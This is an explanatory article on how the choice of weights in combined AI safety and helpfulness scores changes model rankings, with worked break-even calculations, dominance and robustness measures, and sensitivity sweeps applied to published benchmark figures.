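# Sensitivity of model rankings to the weights used in combined safety and helpfulness scores

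## What is a combined safety and helpfulness score, and who chooses its weights?

A combined safety and helpfulness score is a single number for how well an AI model resists misuse and how readily it answers legitimate requests. Evaluators test the two qualities separately and choose weights for how much each one counts. They use these weights to combine the results, so that a leaderboard can rank models from best to worst. Different weights can rank the same models differently. Checking whether the ranking changes with the weights is a form of sensitivity analysis, which statisticians also apply to composite indicators such as national indices of well-being.

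The weights matter because safety and helpfulness tend to conflict. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests often makes it refuse similar-looking harmless ones, such as the routine computing question "How can I kill a docker process?" Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 language models and found a correlation of −0.39 between a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules) and its score for answering harmless requests.

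For two models in their results, the ranking depends on the weights the evaluator chooses. Claude-4.5 scored 98.5 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance and 82.3 for over-refusal, where a higher score means that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. GPT-5 scored 90.2 and 87.9. Claude-4.5 is therefore safer by 8.3 points, and GPT-5 is more helpful by 5.6. If both scores count equally, Claude-4.5 comes first, 90.40 to 89.05. If jailbreak resistance counts for 35% and over-refusal for 65%, GPT-5 comes first, 88.71 to 87.97.

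(The labels stand for small models of each family: gpt-5-mini, claude-haiku-4.5 and, for the Gemini 3 that joins them below, gemini-3-flash-preview. Deniz and colleagues last tested them in November and December 2025, so the figures make a convenient worked example and a poor guide to current models.)

### Weighted sums, weight space and rankings

A criterion is one measured quality that enters the combined score. Jailbreak resistance is a criterion, and Claude-4.5's score on it is 98.5. A weight is the number by which the evaluator multiplies a criterion score, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The weighted sum adds the products:

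S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

For GPT-5 with weights of 0.35 and 0.65, the weighted sum is 0.35 × 90.2 + 0.65 × 87.9 = 88.71. An evaluator could also multiply the scores or require a minimum on each, but the weighted sum is the simplest rule and the one Deniz and colleagues use.

The list of weights, here (0.35, 0.65), is the weight vector, and the set of all permitted vectors is the weight space. With two criteria, the first weight determines the second because they sum to 1, so the space is a line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With a third criterion, such as protection of private data, the space is a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one criterion, and the centre gives each a weight of one third. The nine criteria of *aiXamine* give a shape of the same kind in eight dimensions, which a computer can sample even though it can't be drawn.

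A ranking is the order of the models by combined score. With Gemini 3 added, three weight vectors produce three different rankings (jailbreak resistance comes first in each vector):

| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Over-refusal | Score at (0.5, 0.5) | Score at (0.35, 0.65) | Score at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 | 90.40 | 87.97 | 85.54 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 89.05 | 88.71 | 88.36 |
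| Gemini 3 | 70.3 | 94.4 | 82.35 | 85.97 | 89.58 |

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Changing the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.35, 0.65) reverses only Claude-4.5 and GPT-5, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Changing them from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8) reverses all three pairs, so tau is −1. When there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2. Deniz and colleagues ranked their 15 best models with six weight vectors and report a mean tau of 0.455 between the rankings, which means that about 29 of the 105 pairs (27%) were reversed on average.

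The weights determine how many points on one scale offset a point on the other. At (0.5, 0.5), one point of jailbreak resistance offsets one point of over-refusal; at (0.35, 0.65), it offsets only 0.54. These ratios are meaningful only once the scales are fixed. Suppose an evaluator first rescales each criterion so that the worst of the three models gets 0 and the best gets 1. Jailbreak scores span 28.2 points and over-refusal scores 12.1, so rescaling more than doubles the value of an over-refusal point relative to a jailbreak point. Equal weights on the new scales amount to roughly (0.30, 0.70) on the original ones, and GPT-5 now ranks first with 0.58, while Claude-4.5 and Gemini 3 tie at 0.50. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, explain that the trade-offs in economic indices likewise depend on both the weights and how the attributes are transformed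 and combined.

### Where the weights come from

Economists have argued over weights for longer than AI evaluators have. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Wellbeing* (Decancq and Lugo, 2013), the journal version of the same survey, sorts eight ways of setting weights into three classes: normative (someone makes a value judgement), data-driven, and hybrid. AI evaluation has examples of both normative and data-driven weights.

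The plainest is the equal average. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, compared four versions of OPT-350M, a small open model from Meta: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on examples of good answers), one with direct preference optimisation (DPO, training on pairs of better and worse answers), and one with both. Pant counted the percentage of harmless responses to 50 harmful prompts (HmR) and of helpful responses to 50 ordinary ones (HpR), then took the mean as a "combined alignment score":

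CAS = (HmR + HpR)/2

The version with both kinds of training ranked first with a score of 55, the average of a harmlessness rate of 44 and a helpfulness rate of 66. SFT alone ranked second with 52, from rates of 48 and 56. Pant's abstract describes the top version as better than the others on all metrics, but SFT alone has the higher harmlessness rate. If harmlessness had three quarters of the weight, SFT alone would rank first, 50.0 to 49.5. The choice of equal weights therefore determined the winner here too, and Pant's only stated reason for it is the wish to capture both qualities.

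Instead of fixing one weight vector for everything, an evaluator can write a guide and let a judge choose case by case. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, did this to build training data for a reward model, a model that grades responses during training. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gives each response a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from −2 to 2 and then picks one of five weightings to suit the user's query:

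| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | When the judge should pick it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | The query is completely harmless |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | The query is mostly harmless |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The query is in a grey area and the responses pose a real dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | The query carries clear but not extreme risk |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | The query asks for something dangerous, illegal or severely unethical |

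The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two responses. In an invented example, a useful but slightly careless answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, while a well-explained refusal scores 0 and 1. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the answer scores higher, 1.1 to 0.3. If the weights are swapped, the refusal scores higher, 0.7 to −0.1.

Wen and colleagues do not leave the judge's pick as it stands. GPT-4o annotates each response five times, and they treat disagreement among the five as a sign of uncertainty. They then move the base weighting part of the way towards a target:

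w(final) = w(base) + α × (w(target) − w(base))

If the base weighting favours helpfulness, the target is (1.0, 0.0) when the helpfulness scores were steadier than the safety scores, and the neutral (0.5, 0.5) when they were not. A random draw between 0 and 1 sets the step α, which is how far the weights move from the base towards the target. Larger steps are more likely when the two kinds of score differ more in steadiness. With α = 0.5, a base of (0.7, 0.3) and a target of (1.0, 0.0) give (0.85, 0.15). Across the safety categories of the finished dataset, the average weight on helpfulness ran from 0.27 for sexual crimes to 0.62 for discriminatory depictions. The researchers chose the guide, the five options and the adjustment rule, but did not set a single exchange rate between helpfulness and safety.

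The third source is the data. CRITIC (criteria importance through intercriteria correlation) gives more weight to a criterion on which the things under comparison differ a lot and which does not merely repeat the other criteria. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, use it to rank 158 AI benchmarks, not models, on three criteria: how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, how much room for improvement it leaves, and how widely capable models report results on it. They rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and compute its standard deviation σⱼ and its correlation rⱼₖ with every other criterion k. Then

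Cⱼ = σⱼ × Σₖ (1 − rⱼₖ), and wⱼ = Cⱼ / ΣₖCₖ

A criterion whose scores vary widely gets a large σⱼ, and one with a strong positive correlation with the others gets a small sum. The resulting weights were 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%, close to an equal split of 33.33% each.

CRITIC calculates weights from the scores, but the spread of scores on a criterion doesn't measure how important it is. If every model on a leaderboard leaked private data equally often, CRITIC would give privacy a weight of zero, however much users cared about it. With only two criteria, the correlation term is the same for both and cancels, so spread alone determines the weights. Changing which models are compared can therefore change the weights and the ranking. For the three models above, CRITIC gives weights of about (0.51, 0.49) on the stretched scales and ranks GPT-5 first, but if Gemini 3 is removed, GPT-5 and Claude-4.5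 tie. Settings chosen before the weights are calculated can also affect them. Zhu and colleagues varied the smallest score gap at which their index treats two models as different. When they raised it from 1.5% to 5% of the observed range, the weight on the first criterion rose from 31.68% to 39.14%, though the ranking of benchmarks changed little.

### Why equal weights are also a choice

Most people who would rather not choose weights use equal ones. JRC's *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls equal weighting the most common scheme in composite indicators. The slides list the usual reasons for using it, which are that it is simple and easy to explain, nobody knows how important the elements are, the stakeholders disagree, or the statistical methods have problems. These are decent reasons, but the slides add that equal weighting still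 distributes weights and does not make the indicators contribute equally to the result. In the worked example, with weights of (0.5, 0.5), jailbreak resistance can move the combined score by up to 14.1 points and over-refusal by about 6, because the three models differ more in jailbreak resistance.

An equal split can also mean different weights, depending on what the evaluator counts as one item. Deniz and colleagues' default ranking uses a plain mean over nine groups of tests. Only one group measures over-refusal, so willingness to answer harmless requests gets 11% of the weight, and GPT-5 leads the overall table with 81.8, compared with 80.0 for Claude-4.5. Averaging only the jailbreak resistance and over-refusal groups, with equal weight on each, puts Claude-4.5 ahead of GPT-5 by 1.35 points. Giving equal weight to each test in those two groups reduces that lead to 0.36 points, because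 jailbreak resistance has three tests and over-refusal has four, which makes the group weights 3/7 and 4/7.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a Stanford leaderboard that covered 24 models in its first version, scores each model by its mean over five benchmarks. Three of them reward a model for not complying with harmful requests, and one tests for social bias. Only XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless prompts, and it mixes them with unsafe ones. Harmless requests therefore carry less than a fifth of the total weight, and a model that refused everything could still get full marks on three of the five benchmarks. That may be appropriate for a safety leaderboard, but whoever selected the benchmarks also decided how heavily to penalize over-refusal.

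In the guide by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, the judge chooses equal weights (0.5, 0.5) after judging that a particular kind of query calls for them. The guide treats these weights as no more neutral than any others.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about a combined score can easily confuse three questions: whether the weights are right, whether the scores are accurate, and whether the weights affect the ranking of the models at all.

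Choosing the weights is a value judgement, as Decancq and Lugo argue, and they ask for weights that are explicit, open to public scrutiny and respectful of people's own preferences. A hospital and a games company can disagree about how much an unnecessary refusal matters without either being wrong, and further testing of the models will not settle their disagreement.

The accuracy of the scores depends on how they are measured. Pant's harmlessness rates of 48% and 44% come from 50 prompts, so they differ by only two responses (24 against 22). The difference also depends on a cut-off that Pant set after inspecting samples by hand. Better weights would not fix these problems. A result about measurement error also does not justify a set of weights. Zhu and colleagues recommend CRITIC over equal weighting because its rankings hold up slightly better when they add random noise to the scores, but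 this does not establish how much each criterion should count.

Whether the order of the models depends on the weights can be calculated by taking the published scores as given and specifying which weights are permissible. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), in an early review of composite indicators for the European Commission, recommended this kind of sensitivity analysis as a test of robustness. They also wrote that builders of an index should be transparent about judgements such as the weighting, and warned that the weighting could be challenged politically. Pant's SFT model beats the base model on both criteria, 48 to 42 and 56 to 22, so no positive weights can reverse their order, a relation known as dominance. The order of Claude-4.5 and GPT-5 changes at a break-even weight somewhere between 0.35 and 0.5 on jailbreak resistance.

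## When does a change of weight reverse two models?

The weight at which Claude-4.5 and GPT-5 change places depends only on the gaps between their scores. Let w be the weight on safety, which leaves 1 − w for helpfulness. Suppose that model A is more helpful by a points and model B is safer by b points. A's lead in the combined score is then

S(A) − S(B) = (1 − w)a − wb = a − w(a + b)

At w = 0 only helpfulness counts, and A leads by a. As weight moves to safety the lead shrinks at a constant rate, until at w = 1 model B leads by b. A straight line that starts above zero and ends below it crosses zero exactly once. The crossing is the break-even weight:

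w* = a/(a + b)

Model A, the more helpful one, ranks higher when the weight on safety is below the break-even weight w*, and model B, the safer one, ranks higher when it is above w*. GPT-5 is 5.6 points more helpful than Claude-4.5, and Claude-4.5 is 8.3 points safer, so their break-even weight is 5.6/(5.6 + 8.3) = 0.403. GPT-5 therefore ranks first when jailbreak resistance gets 40% of the weight, and Claude-4.5 ranks first when it gets 41%.

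The break-even weight depends only on the ratio of the two gaps, because w*/(1 − w*) = a/b. If both models lost 30 points on both criteria, it would still be 0.403. The evaluator can therefore decide whether a point of jailbreak resistance is worth more than 0.67 of a point of over-refusal. If it is, Claude-4.5 ranks above GPT-5. Some people will find this easier to judge than whether safety should count for 40% or 41%.

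The same arithmetic applies to any weighted ranking. In *The General Stability of Ranking*, Chen and Jagadish (2026) use the example of a hiring committee. Candidate A scores 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, and candidate B scores 99 and 89. They compute the totals with aptitude weights of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and B overtakes A only at 0.8. A leads by 6 on experience and B leads by 2 on aptitude, so the formula puts the exact tie at an aptitude weight of 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.

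### Pairs that no weight can reverse

The derivation assumed that each model leads on one criterion. If A leads on both, its combined score is higher for every w from 0 to 1, so no break-even weight exists. This relation is called dominance, and it holds between Pant's SFT model and the base model.

*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) proves that an item ranked above another under the initial weights stays above it under every possible weighting if and only if it dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion. The argument just given shows that dominance is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if the leader trails on any criterion, putting all the weight on that criterion reverses the order.

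If two models have the same helpfulness score and one is safer, the safer one dominates. It ranks higher at every positive weight on safety, and the two tie only when that weight is zero.

### Six models on two criteria

Six models from the results of Deniz and colleagues serve as the example from here on. Over-refusal is the helpfulness criterion, and the other three columns measure kinds of safety:

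| Model | Over-refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Privacy | Safety alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 69.4 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.4 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 93.2 |
| Claude-4.5 | 82.3 | 98.5 | 78.7 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 51.4 | 91.1 | 97.5 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3 | 73.2 | 68.4 | 97.0 |
| GPT-120B | 72.4 | 91.9 | 76.9 | 98.2 |

Higher scores are better in every column. The jailbreak tests include harmful requests hidden in ciphers and an attacking model that keeps rewriting its prompts. The privacy tests include checks for whether a model reproduces real email addresses from its training data. The safety alignment tests cover many kinds of harmful requests, most of them made openly, and the six models' scores on these tests differ by only 5 points.

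As with the three models introduced earlier, Grok 4 here means a small variant (Grok 4 Fast), and these scores do not show current standings. GPT-120B is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which was also the judge for many of the tests. When the researchers rescored everything with a different judge, Google's Gemma3-27B, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985.

Six models make 15 pairs. Deniz and colleagues do not publish break-even weights, so the ones below are a fresh calculation from their rounded scores for over-refusal and jailbreak resistance, with w as the weight on jailbreak resistance:

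| Break-even weight | Ahead below it | Ahead above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 |
| 0.143 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| 0.192 | Grok 4 | Claude-4.5 |
| 0.204 | GPT-4o | Claude-4.5 |
| 0.219 | GPT-4o | Grok 4 |
| 0.246 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5 |
| 0.300 | Gemini 3 | Claude-4.5 |
| 0.352 | GPT-4o | GPT-120B |
| 0.403 | GPT-5 | Claude-4.5 |
| 0.460 | Grok 4 | GPT-120B |
| 0.505 | Gemini 3 | GPT-120B |
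| 0.678 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
| 0.901 | GPT-5 | GPT-120B |
| None | Claude-4.5 (over GPT-120B) | Claude-4.5 |
| None | Gemini 3 (over GPT-4o) | Gemini 3 |

Only two of the 15 pairs never reverse, because one model dominates the other. Claude-4.5 beats GPT-120B on both criteria. Gemini 3 and GPT-4o both score 94.4 for over-refusal, but Gemini 3 scores 18.9 points higher for resisting jailbreaks. Each of the other 13 pairs reverses at a different weight, so the evaluator can produce 14 different rankings of the six models by moving the weight from 0 to 1.

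Most of those reversals don't change which model ranks first. Gemini 3 leads below w = 0.246, GPT-5 leads from there to 0.403, and Claude-4.5 leads above that. Gemini 3 and Claude-4.5 swap at 0.300, but they only exchange second and third place because GPT-5 is ahead of both. Positions further down the table change more. As w rises, Gemini 3 drops from first to fifth and GPT-4o from second to last.

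Rescaling the criteria changes the break-even weights too. If each criterion is rescaled so that the worst of the six models scores 0 and the best scores 1, the break-even weight of GPT-5 and Claude-4.5 rises from 0.403 to 0.591. The two dominated pairs keep their order at every weight. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in a revised *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, point out that dominated pairs keep their order under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher, even if it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. An evaluator who doubts that a one-point difference means the same at 50 as at 95 can therefore still rely on dominance.

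### How many pairs depend on the weight

With two criteria, the number of pairs that can reverse can be found by comparing the ranking by safety alone with the ranking by helpfulness alone, without computing 13 break-even weights. Each pair whose order differs between the two rankings has a break-even weight between 0 and 1, while a pair in the same order in both is dominated.

Suppose that no two models tie on either criterion, and that D of the N pairs are in opposite orders. The other N − D are in the same order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (N − 2D)/N. Rearranged, this gives

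share of pairs whose order depends on the weight = D/N = (1 − tau)/2

Foster and colleagues instead give the share of comparisons that hold at every weight, which is (1 + tau)/2. Changing the weight can reverse no pairs if safety and helpfulness rank the models identically, half the pairs if the two rankings are unrelated (a tau of 0), and every pair if they are exact opposites.

The formula is exact for this example only if GPT-4o is left out, because GPT-4o ties with Gemini 3. The remaining five models make ten pairs. One pair (Claude-4.5 and GPT-120B) is in the same order on both criteria and the other nine are in opposite orders, so tau is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8 and the share of pairs that can reverse is 0.9. If GPT-4o is included and the tie adds nothing to either count, tau is (1 − 13)/15, again −0.8. The formula still gives 0.9, but the true share is 13/15 = 0.87, because the formula counts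 the tied pair as half a reversal.

Safety and helpfulness rankings disagree more sharply for the six models than for models in general. Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 across all their results. If the scores were jointly normal, that correlation would correspond to a tau of about −0.26, and the order of roughly 63% of pairs would depend on the weight. This estimate is rough, since real scores with a ceiling at 100 are not normally distributed.

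### What makes a ranking fragile

Disagreement between the criteria determines how many pairs can reverse. Whether a particular pair reverses under a small change of weight also depends on how close the combined scores are. The formula for A's lead gives the distance from the evaluator's weight to the break-even weight:

distance = (gap between the combined scores)/(a + b)

Three pairs show why the gap alone is a poor guide. At equal weights their combined scores differ by similar amounts:

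| Pair (leader first) | Gap at w = 0.5 | a + b | Distance to break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-120B and Grok 4 | 1.40 | 34.6 | 0.040 |
| Claude-4.5 and GPT-5 | 1.35 | 13.9 | 0.097 |
| Gemini 3 and Grok 4 | 1.60 | 9.0 | 0.178 |

Reversing Gemini 3 and Grok 4 takes a change of weight more than four times as large as reversing GPT-120B and Grok 4 does. GPT-120B and Grok 4 are very different models with similar averages, so a small change of weight has a large effect on the gap between their scores. Gemini 3 and GPT-120B are the easiest pair to reverse at equal weights, because Gemini 3 leads by only 0.20 points and a + b is large, at 43.6. Increasing the weight on jailbreak resistance by half a percentage point reverses them.

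Foster and colleagues measure how robust a ranking of two items is under any number of criteria. They divide the leader's margin under the initial weights by the sum of that margin and the other item's largest lead on any single criterion. Robustness ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that no weighting can reverse the pair. They apply the measure to the United Nations' Human Development Index for 2004, which weighted health, education and income equally. Australia beat Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland beat Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead on all three criteria, so the robustness of its lead was 1. Canada led Ireland by 0.037 on health, so the robustness of Ireland's lead was 0.006/0.043 = 0.14. That order reverses once the weights have moved 14% of the way from equal shares to health alone, which raises health's weight from 33% to about 43%.

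In that index, 69.8% of the 15,576 pairs among 177 countries kept the same order at every weighting, because people in high-income countries also tend to have long lives and good schooling. Among the ten highest-ranked countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs did. A model leaderboard would probably show a similar pattern. Models near the top tend to have similar totals but different component scores, because a model that trails on everything does not get there. Readers also care most about the order of these top models.

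The order of a long list can be sensitive to the weights even when the criteria mostly agree. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) examines CSMetrics, which ranks computer science departments by combining measured and predicted citations. As the weight between the two goes from 0 to 1, the top 100 departments appear in 336 different orders, each covering an average of 0.3% of the range. If the swaps happen one at a time, only 335 of the 4,950 pairs reverse, or about 7%. In the paper's example, a ranking published with a weight of 0.3 on measured citations puts Cornell eleventh, while the order that covers the largest part of the range, about 2%, puts it tenth.

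Whether a ranking counts as fragile depends on what the reader wants from it. Chen and Jagadish give a second hiring example with six candidates, in which the order A, B, C, D, E, F holds only while the weight on aptitude is between 8/17 and 12/25, or 0.471 and 0.480. C and D swap on one side of that range, and E and F swap on the other. Candidate A dominates the others, so A ranks first at every weight. A committee hiring one person can therefore ignore the instability, but a committee choosing three people to interview cannot, because the swap between C and D changes who gets the third place.

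### More than two criteria

In the triangle of three-criterion weights, a pair of models ties along a line instead of at a point. Add privacy to the example. GPT-5 is 5.6 points better than Claude-4.5 on over-refusal, 8.3 worse on jailbreak resistance and 9.3 worse on privacy, so the two tie wherever

5.6 × w(over-refusal) = 8.3 × w(jailbreak) + 9.3 × w(privacy)

When privacy has no weight, GPT-5 and Claude-4.5 tie at a weight of 0.403 on jailbreak resistance, as they did with two criteria. When jailbreak resistance has no weight, they tie at 0.376 on privacy. The line between these two points cuts off the over-refusal corner of the triangle. GPT-5 outranks Claude-4.5 only inside that corner, which makes up about 15% of the triangle's area. With two criteria, GPT-5 was ahead along 40% of the segment.

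The general rule has the same form. For models i and j with scores sᵢₖ and sⱼₖ on criterion k, the tie occurs where

Σₖ wₖ(sᵢₖ − sⱼₖ) = 0

This is the equation of a plane, or of a hyperplane when there are more than three criteria. Asudeh and colleagues call it the ordering exchange of the pair. It passes through the interior of the weight space if each model scores higher on at least one criterion, but not if one model dominates the other. With n models there are at most n(n − 1)/2 planes, which is 15 for the six models here and 7,260 for all 121 that Deniz and colleagues tested. The planes divide the weight space into regions, and every weight vector within a region gives the same ranking.

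Adding a criterion can only make dominance rarer, because a trailing model may lead on the new criterion. In the example, two of the 15 pairs have a dominant model when only over-refusal and jailbreak resistance are scored. Adding privacy ends Gemini 3's dominance of GPT-4o, because GPT-4o scores 26 points higher on privacy. Adding safety alignment then ends Claude-4.5's dominance of GPT-120B, because GPT-120B scores 98.2 on it and Claude-4.5 scores 97.0. After that, any of the 15 pairs can be reversed by some choice of weights.

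Some reversals matter more than others because they occur across a larger share of the possible weightings. With over-refusal, jailbreak resistance and privacy as the criteria, GPT-4o outranks Gemini 3 in 58% of weightings. With four criteria, GPT-120B outranks Claude-4.5 in less than 1% of weightings, and only when safety alignment alone has more than 60% of the weight. A count of dominated pairs, meaning pairs whose order no change of weights can reverse, treats these two cases alike, so it exaggerates the fragility of a ranking with many criteria.

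Foster and colleagues found the same decline in the 2008 Environmental Performance Index, which ranked 149 countries. Its data can be grouped into two, six or ten components, with weights that leave every country's score unchanged. With two components, 47.4% of comparisons held at every weighting, compared with 4.2% with six and 1.5% with ten. The share falls because the finer components rank countries differently, and the broad averages had hidden those differences. Adding components does not lower the share by itself, since Foster and colleagues prove that duplicating a component and dividing its weight between the copies has no effect on robustness. A leaderboard that reports "safety" as one number hides differences between its safety measures in the same way.

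When there are many criteria, Kendall's tau no longer gives the exact share of dominated pairs, but it still gives an upper limit. A dominated pair must be in the same order on every criterion, so the share of such pairs cannot exceed (1 + tau)/2 for the two criteria that agree least. This limit is 78% for the Human Development Index, where the true share is 69.8%, and 43% for the six-component environmental index, ten times the true share. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013) also connect the prevalence of robust comparisons with tau in *Composite Indices*, the journal version of this work.

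Because the boundaries are flat, the region of weights that gives each ranking is convex, as Chen and Jagadish note. If a safety team's weights and a product team's weights give the same ranking, any weighted average of the two will give it too. With two criteria, one pass down the list is enough to measure how much of the weight space gives a particular ranking. No efficient exact method is known for many criteria, and Asudeh and colleagues estimate the share by drawing weight vectors at random.

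## How far can the weights move before the ranking changes?

With two criteria, one break-even weight determines when a pair of models reverses. With three or more, raising one weight means lowering others, and an evaluator can spread that loss in many ways. The usual first test, one-at-a-time perturbation, always spreads it in proportion:

1. Choose one criterion and give it a new weight between 0 and 1.
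2. Multiply every other weight by (1 − new)/(1 − old). The weights still sum to 1, and the other criteria keep the same proportions to one another.
3. Recompute the combined scores and rank the models again.
4. Repeat this across the range from 0 to 1, record the interval in which the order (or only the winner) stays the same, and move on to the next criterion.

O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues (2026), in *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model*, study intervals of this kind.

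This example compares GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude-4.5 and GPT-4o on over-refusal, jailbreak resistance and privacy. Weight vectors below list the criteria in that order. With equal weights, Claude-4.5 ranks first with 86.50, followed by GPT-5 (82.50), GPT-4o (78.97) and Gemini 3 (76.60). These scores and all later results for these models are new calculations from the rounded figures that Deniz and colleagues published.

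If the evaluator raises the weight on over-refusal from 0.333 to 0.589, the factor in step 2 is 0.411/0.667 = 0.616, so the weights on jailbreak resistance and privacy each fall to 0.205. GPT-4o then ties with Claude-4.5 at 84.89.

The two-criterion formula gives the same answer without trial and error. Because the weights on jailbreak resistance and privacy stay in fixed proportion, the two act as a single blended criterion. Claude-4.5 leads GPT-4o by 17.35 points on the blend (88.60 to 71.25), and GPT-4o leads by 12.1 on over-refusal, so the break-even weight on over-refusal is 17.35/(17.35 + 12.1) = 0.589.

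The three sweeps give these intervals:

| Weight moved | Whole order holds | Claude-4.5 stays first | Model that overtakes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 0 to 0.568 | 0 to 0.589 | GPT-4o |
| Jailbreak resistance | 0.267 to 0.408 | 0.206 to 1 | GPT-4o |
| Privacy | 0.267 to 0.427 | 0 to 0.585 | GPT-4o |

Analysts often reduce such a table to its most critical criterion. Triantaphyllou and Sánchez (1997) set out a method for testing weights in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods*. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, a guide to a common technique for setting weights, defines the most critical criterion as the one whose weight needs the smallest change to reverse the order of two alternatives. A stricter version counts only changes that affect the top alternative.

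If only a change in first place counts, jailbreak resistance is the critical criterion. Claude-4.5 loses first place when the weight on jailbreak resistance falls by 0.127, while the other two weights have to rise by about 0.25. If any swap counts, jailbreak resistance and privacy are equally critical, because lowering either weight by 0.067 changes the order. Lowering the weight on jailbreak resistance moves GPT-4o above GPT-5, and lowering the weight on privacy moves Gemini 3 above GPT-4o.

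Jailbreak resistance is called "critical" because Claude-4.5 and GPT-4o are 47.1 points apart on it, so a small change in its weight has a large effect on the gap between their totals. The term refers to this sensitivity, not to how important jailbreak resistance is.

### The nearest weights that change the winner

Barron and Schmidt (1988), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Additive Multiattribute Value Models*, look for the set of weights closest to the starting ones that makes the leader tie with a chosen rival. The weights can change in any combination, since people who disagree with an evaluator's weights have no reason to change one and keep the rest in proportion. The paper gives an entropy-based procedure that starts from equal weights and a least-squares procedure that can start from any weights.

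The least-squares version is easy to write down. Let dₖ be the leader's score minus the rival's on criterion k, let d̄ be the plain average of those differences, and let G be the leader's current margin in the combined score. The nearest weights that produce a tie are

vₖ = wₖ − G(dₖ − d̄)/Σⱼ(dⱼ − d̄)²

as long as none of them comes out negative. For Claude-4.5 and GPT-4o the differences are −12.1, 47.1 and −12.4. The margin is 7.53, the sum of squares is about 2,348, and the nearest tie is at (0.396, 0.206, 0.397).

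Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread, so a natural entropy version picks the most even weights that produce a tie. Here it gives the same weights to within 0.001.

Barron and Schmidt also allow for a margin. For GPT-4o to win by a full point, the nearest weights are (0.40, 0.19, 0.41).

This is almost exactly where the tie fell in the jailbreak sweep, but the agreement is a coincidence. GPT-4o's leads on over-refusal and privacy are nearly equal, so the smallest weight change that produces a tie takes weight from jailbreak resistance and splits it evenly between those two, as the sweep does. If GPT-4o had led on privacy alone, the nearest tie would have been at weights the sweep doesn't cover.

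Overtaking the leader is not always enough to win. By the same formula, Gemini 3 draws level with Claude-4.5 at (0.595, 0.116, 0.289), where both score 83.1. But GPT-4o scores 88.5 there, so Gemini 3 is only competing for second place. *Novel types of sensitivity analysis for additive multiple criteria decision making methods* (1995) covers the stricter problem of finding the smallest change of weights that puts a given alternative first. For the three rivals the answers are:

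| New winner | Nearest weights at which it ties for first | Distance from equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | (0.396, 0.206, 0.397) | 0.155 |
| GPT-5 | (0.610, 0.209, 0.181) | 0.340 |
| Gemini 3 | (0.672, 0.190, 0.138) | 0.417 |

The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in the weights. It is useful for comparing rivals but hard to interpret alone, and the weight vectors are probably more informative. Ringuest (1997) judges how sensitive a decision is by the weights another alternative would need to become preferred. For GPT-4o to win, a user has to give jailbreak resistance about half the weight given to each of privacy and willingness to answer harmless requests. That is a plausible choice for, say, a company whose staff handle customer records and have little reason to attack the model. For Gemini 3 to win, a user has to put two thirds of the weight on over-refusal.

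### Winners that the sweeps miss

GPT-5 ranks second at equal weights but doesn't lead at any point in the three sweeps. Gemini 3 doesn't lead either, although it ties with GPT-4o when over-refusal has all the weight. An evaluator who relied on the sweeps would conclude that only Claude-4.5 and GPT-4o can lead.

That conclusion is wrong. With weights of (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), GPT-5 leads Claude-4.5 by 86.6 to 86.0. With weights of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), Gemini 3 leads GPT-4o by 89.3 to 87.8.

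The sweeps miss the weights at which GPT-5 or Gemini 3 leads because each sweep follows a straight line through the triangle of weights, from one corner through the starting point to the opposite side. GPT-5 can lead only if over-refusal has at least 0.597 of the weight, and Gemini 3 only if over-refusal has at least 0.672. The jailbreak and privacy sweeps never give over-refusal more than half. For either model to lead, jailbreak resistance must also have more weight than privacy, and the over-refusal sweep keeps those two equal.

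The sweep passes through (0.615, 0.1925, 0.1925) and narrowly misses (0.615, 0.205, 0.180), where GPT-5 leads. Moving 1.25 percentage points of weight from privacy to jailbreak resistance is therefore enough to change the winner.

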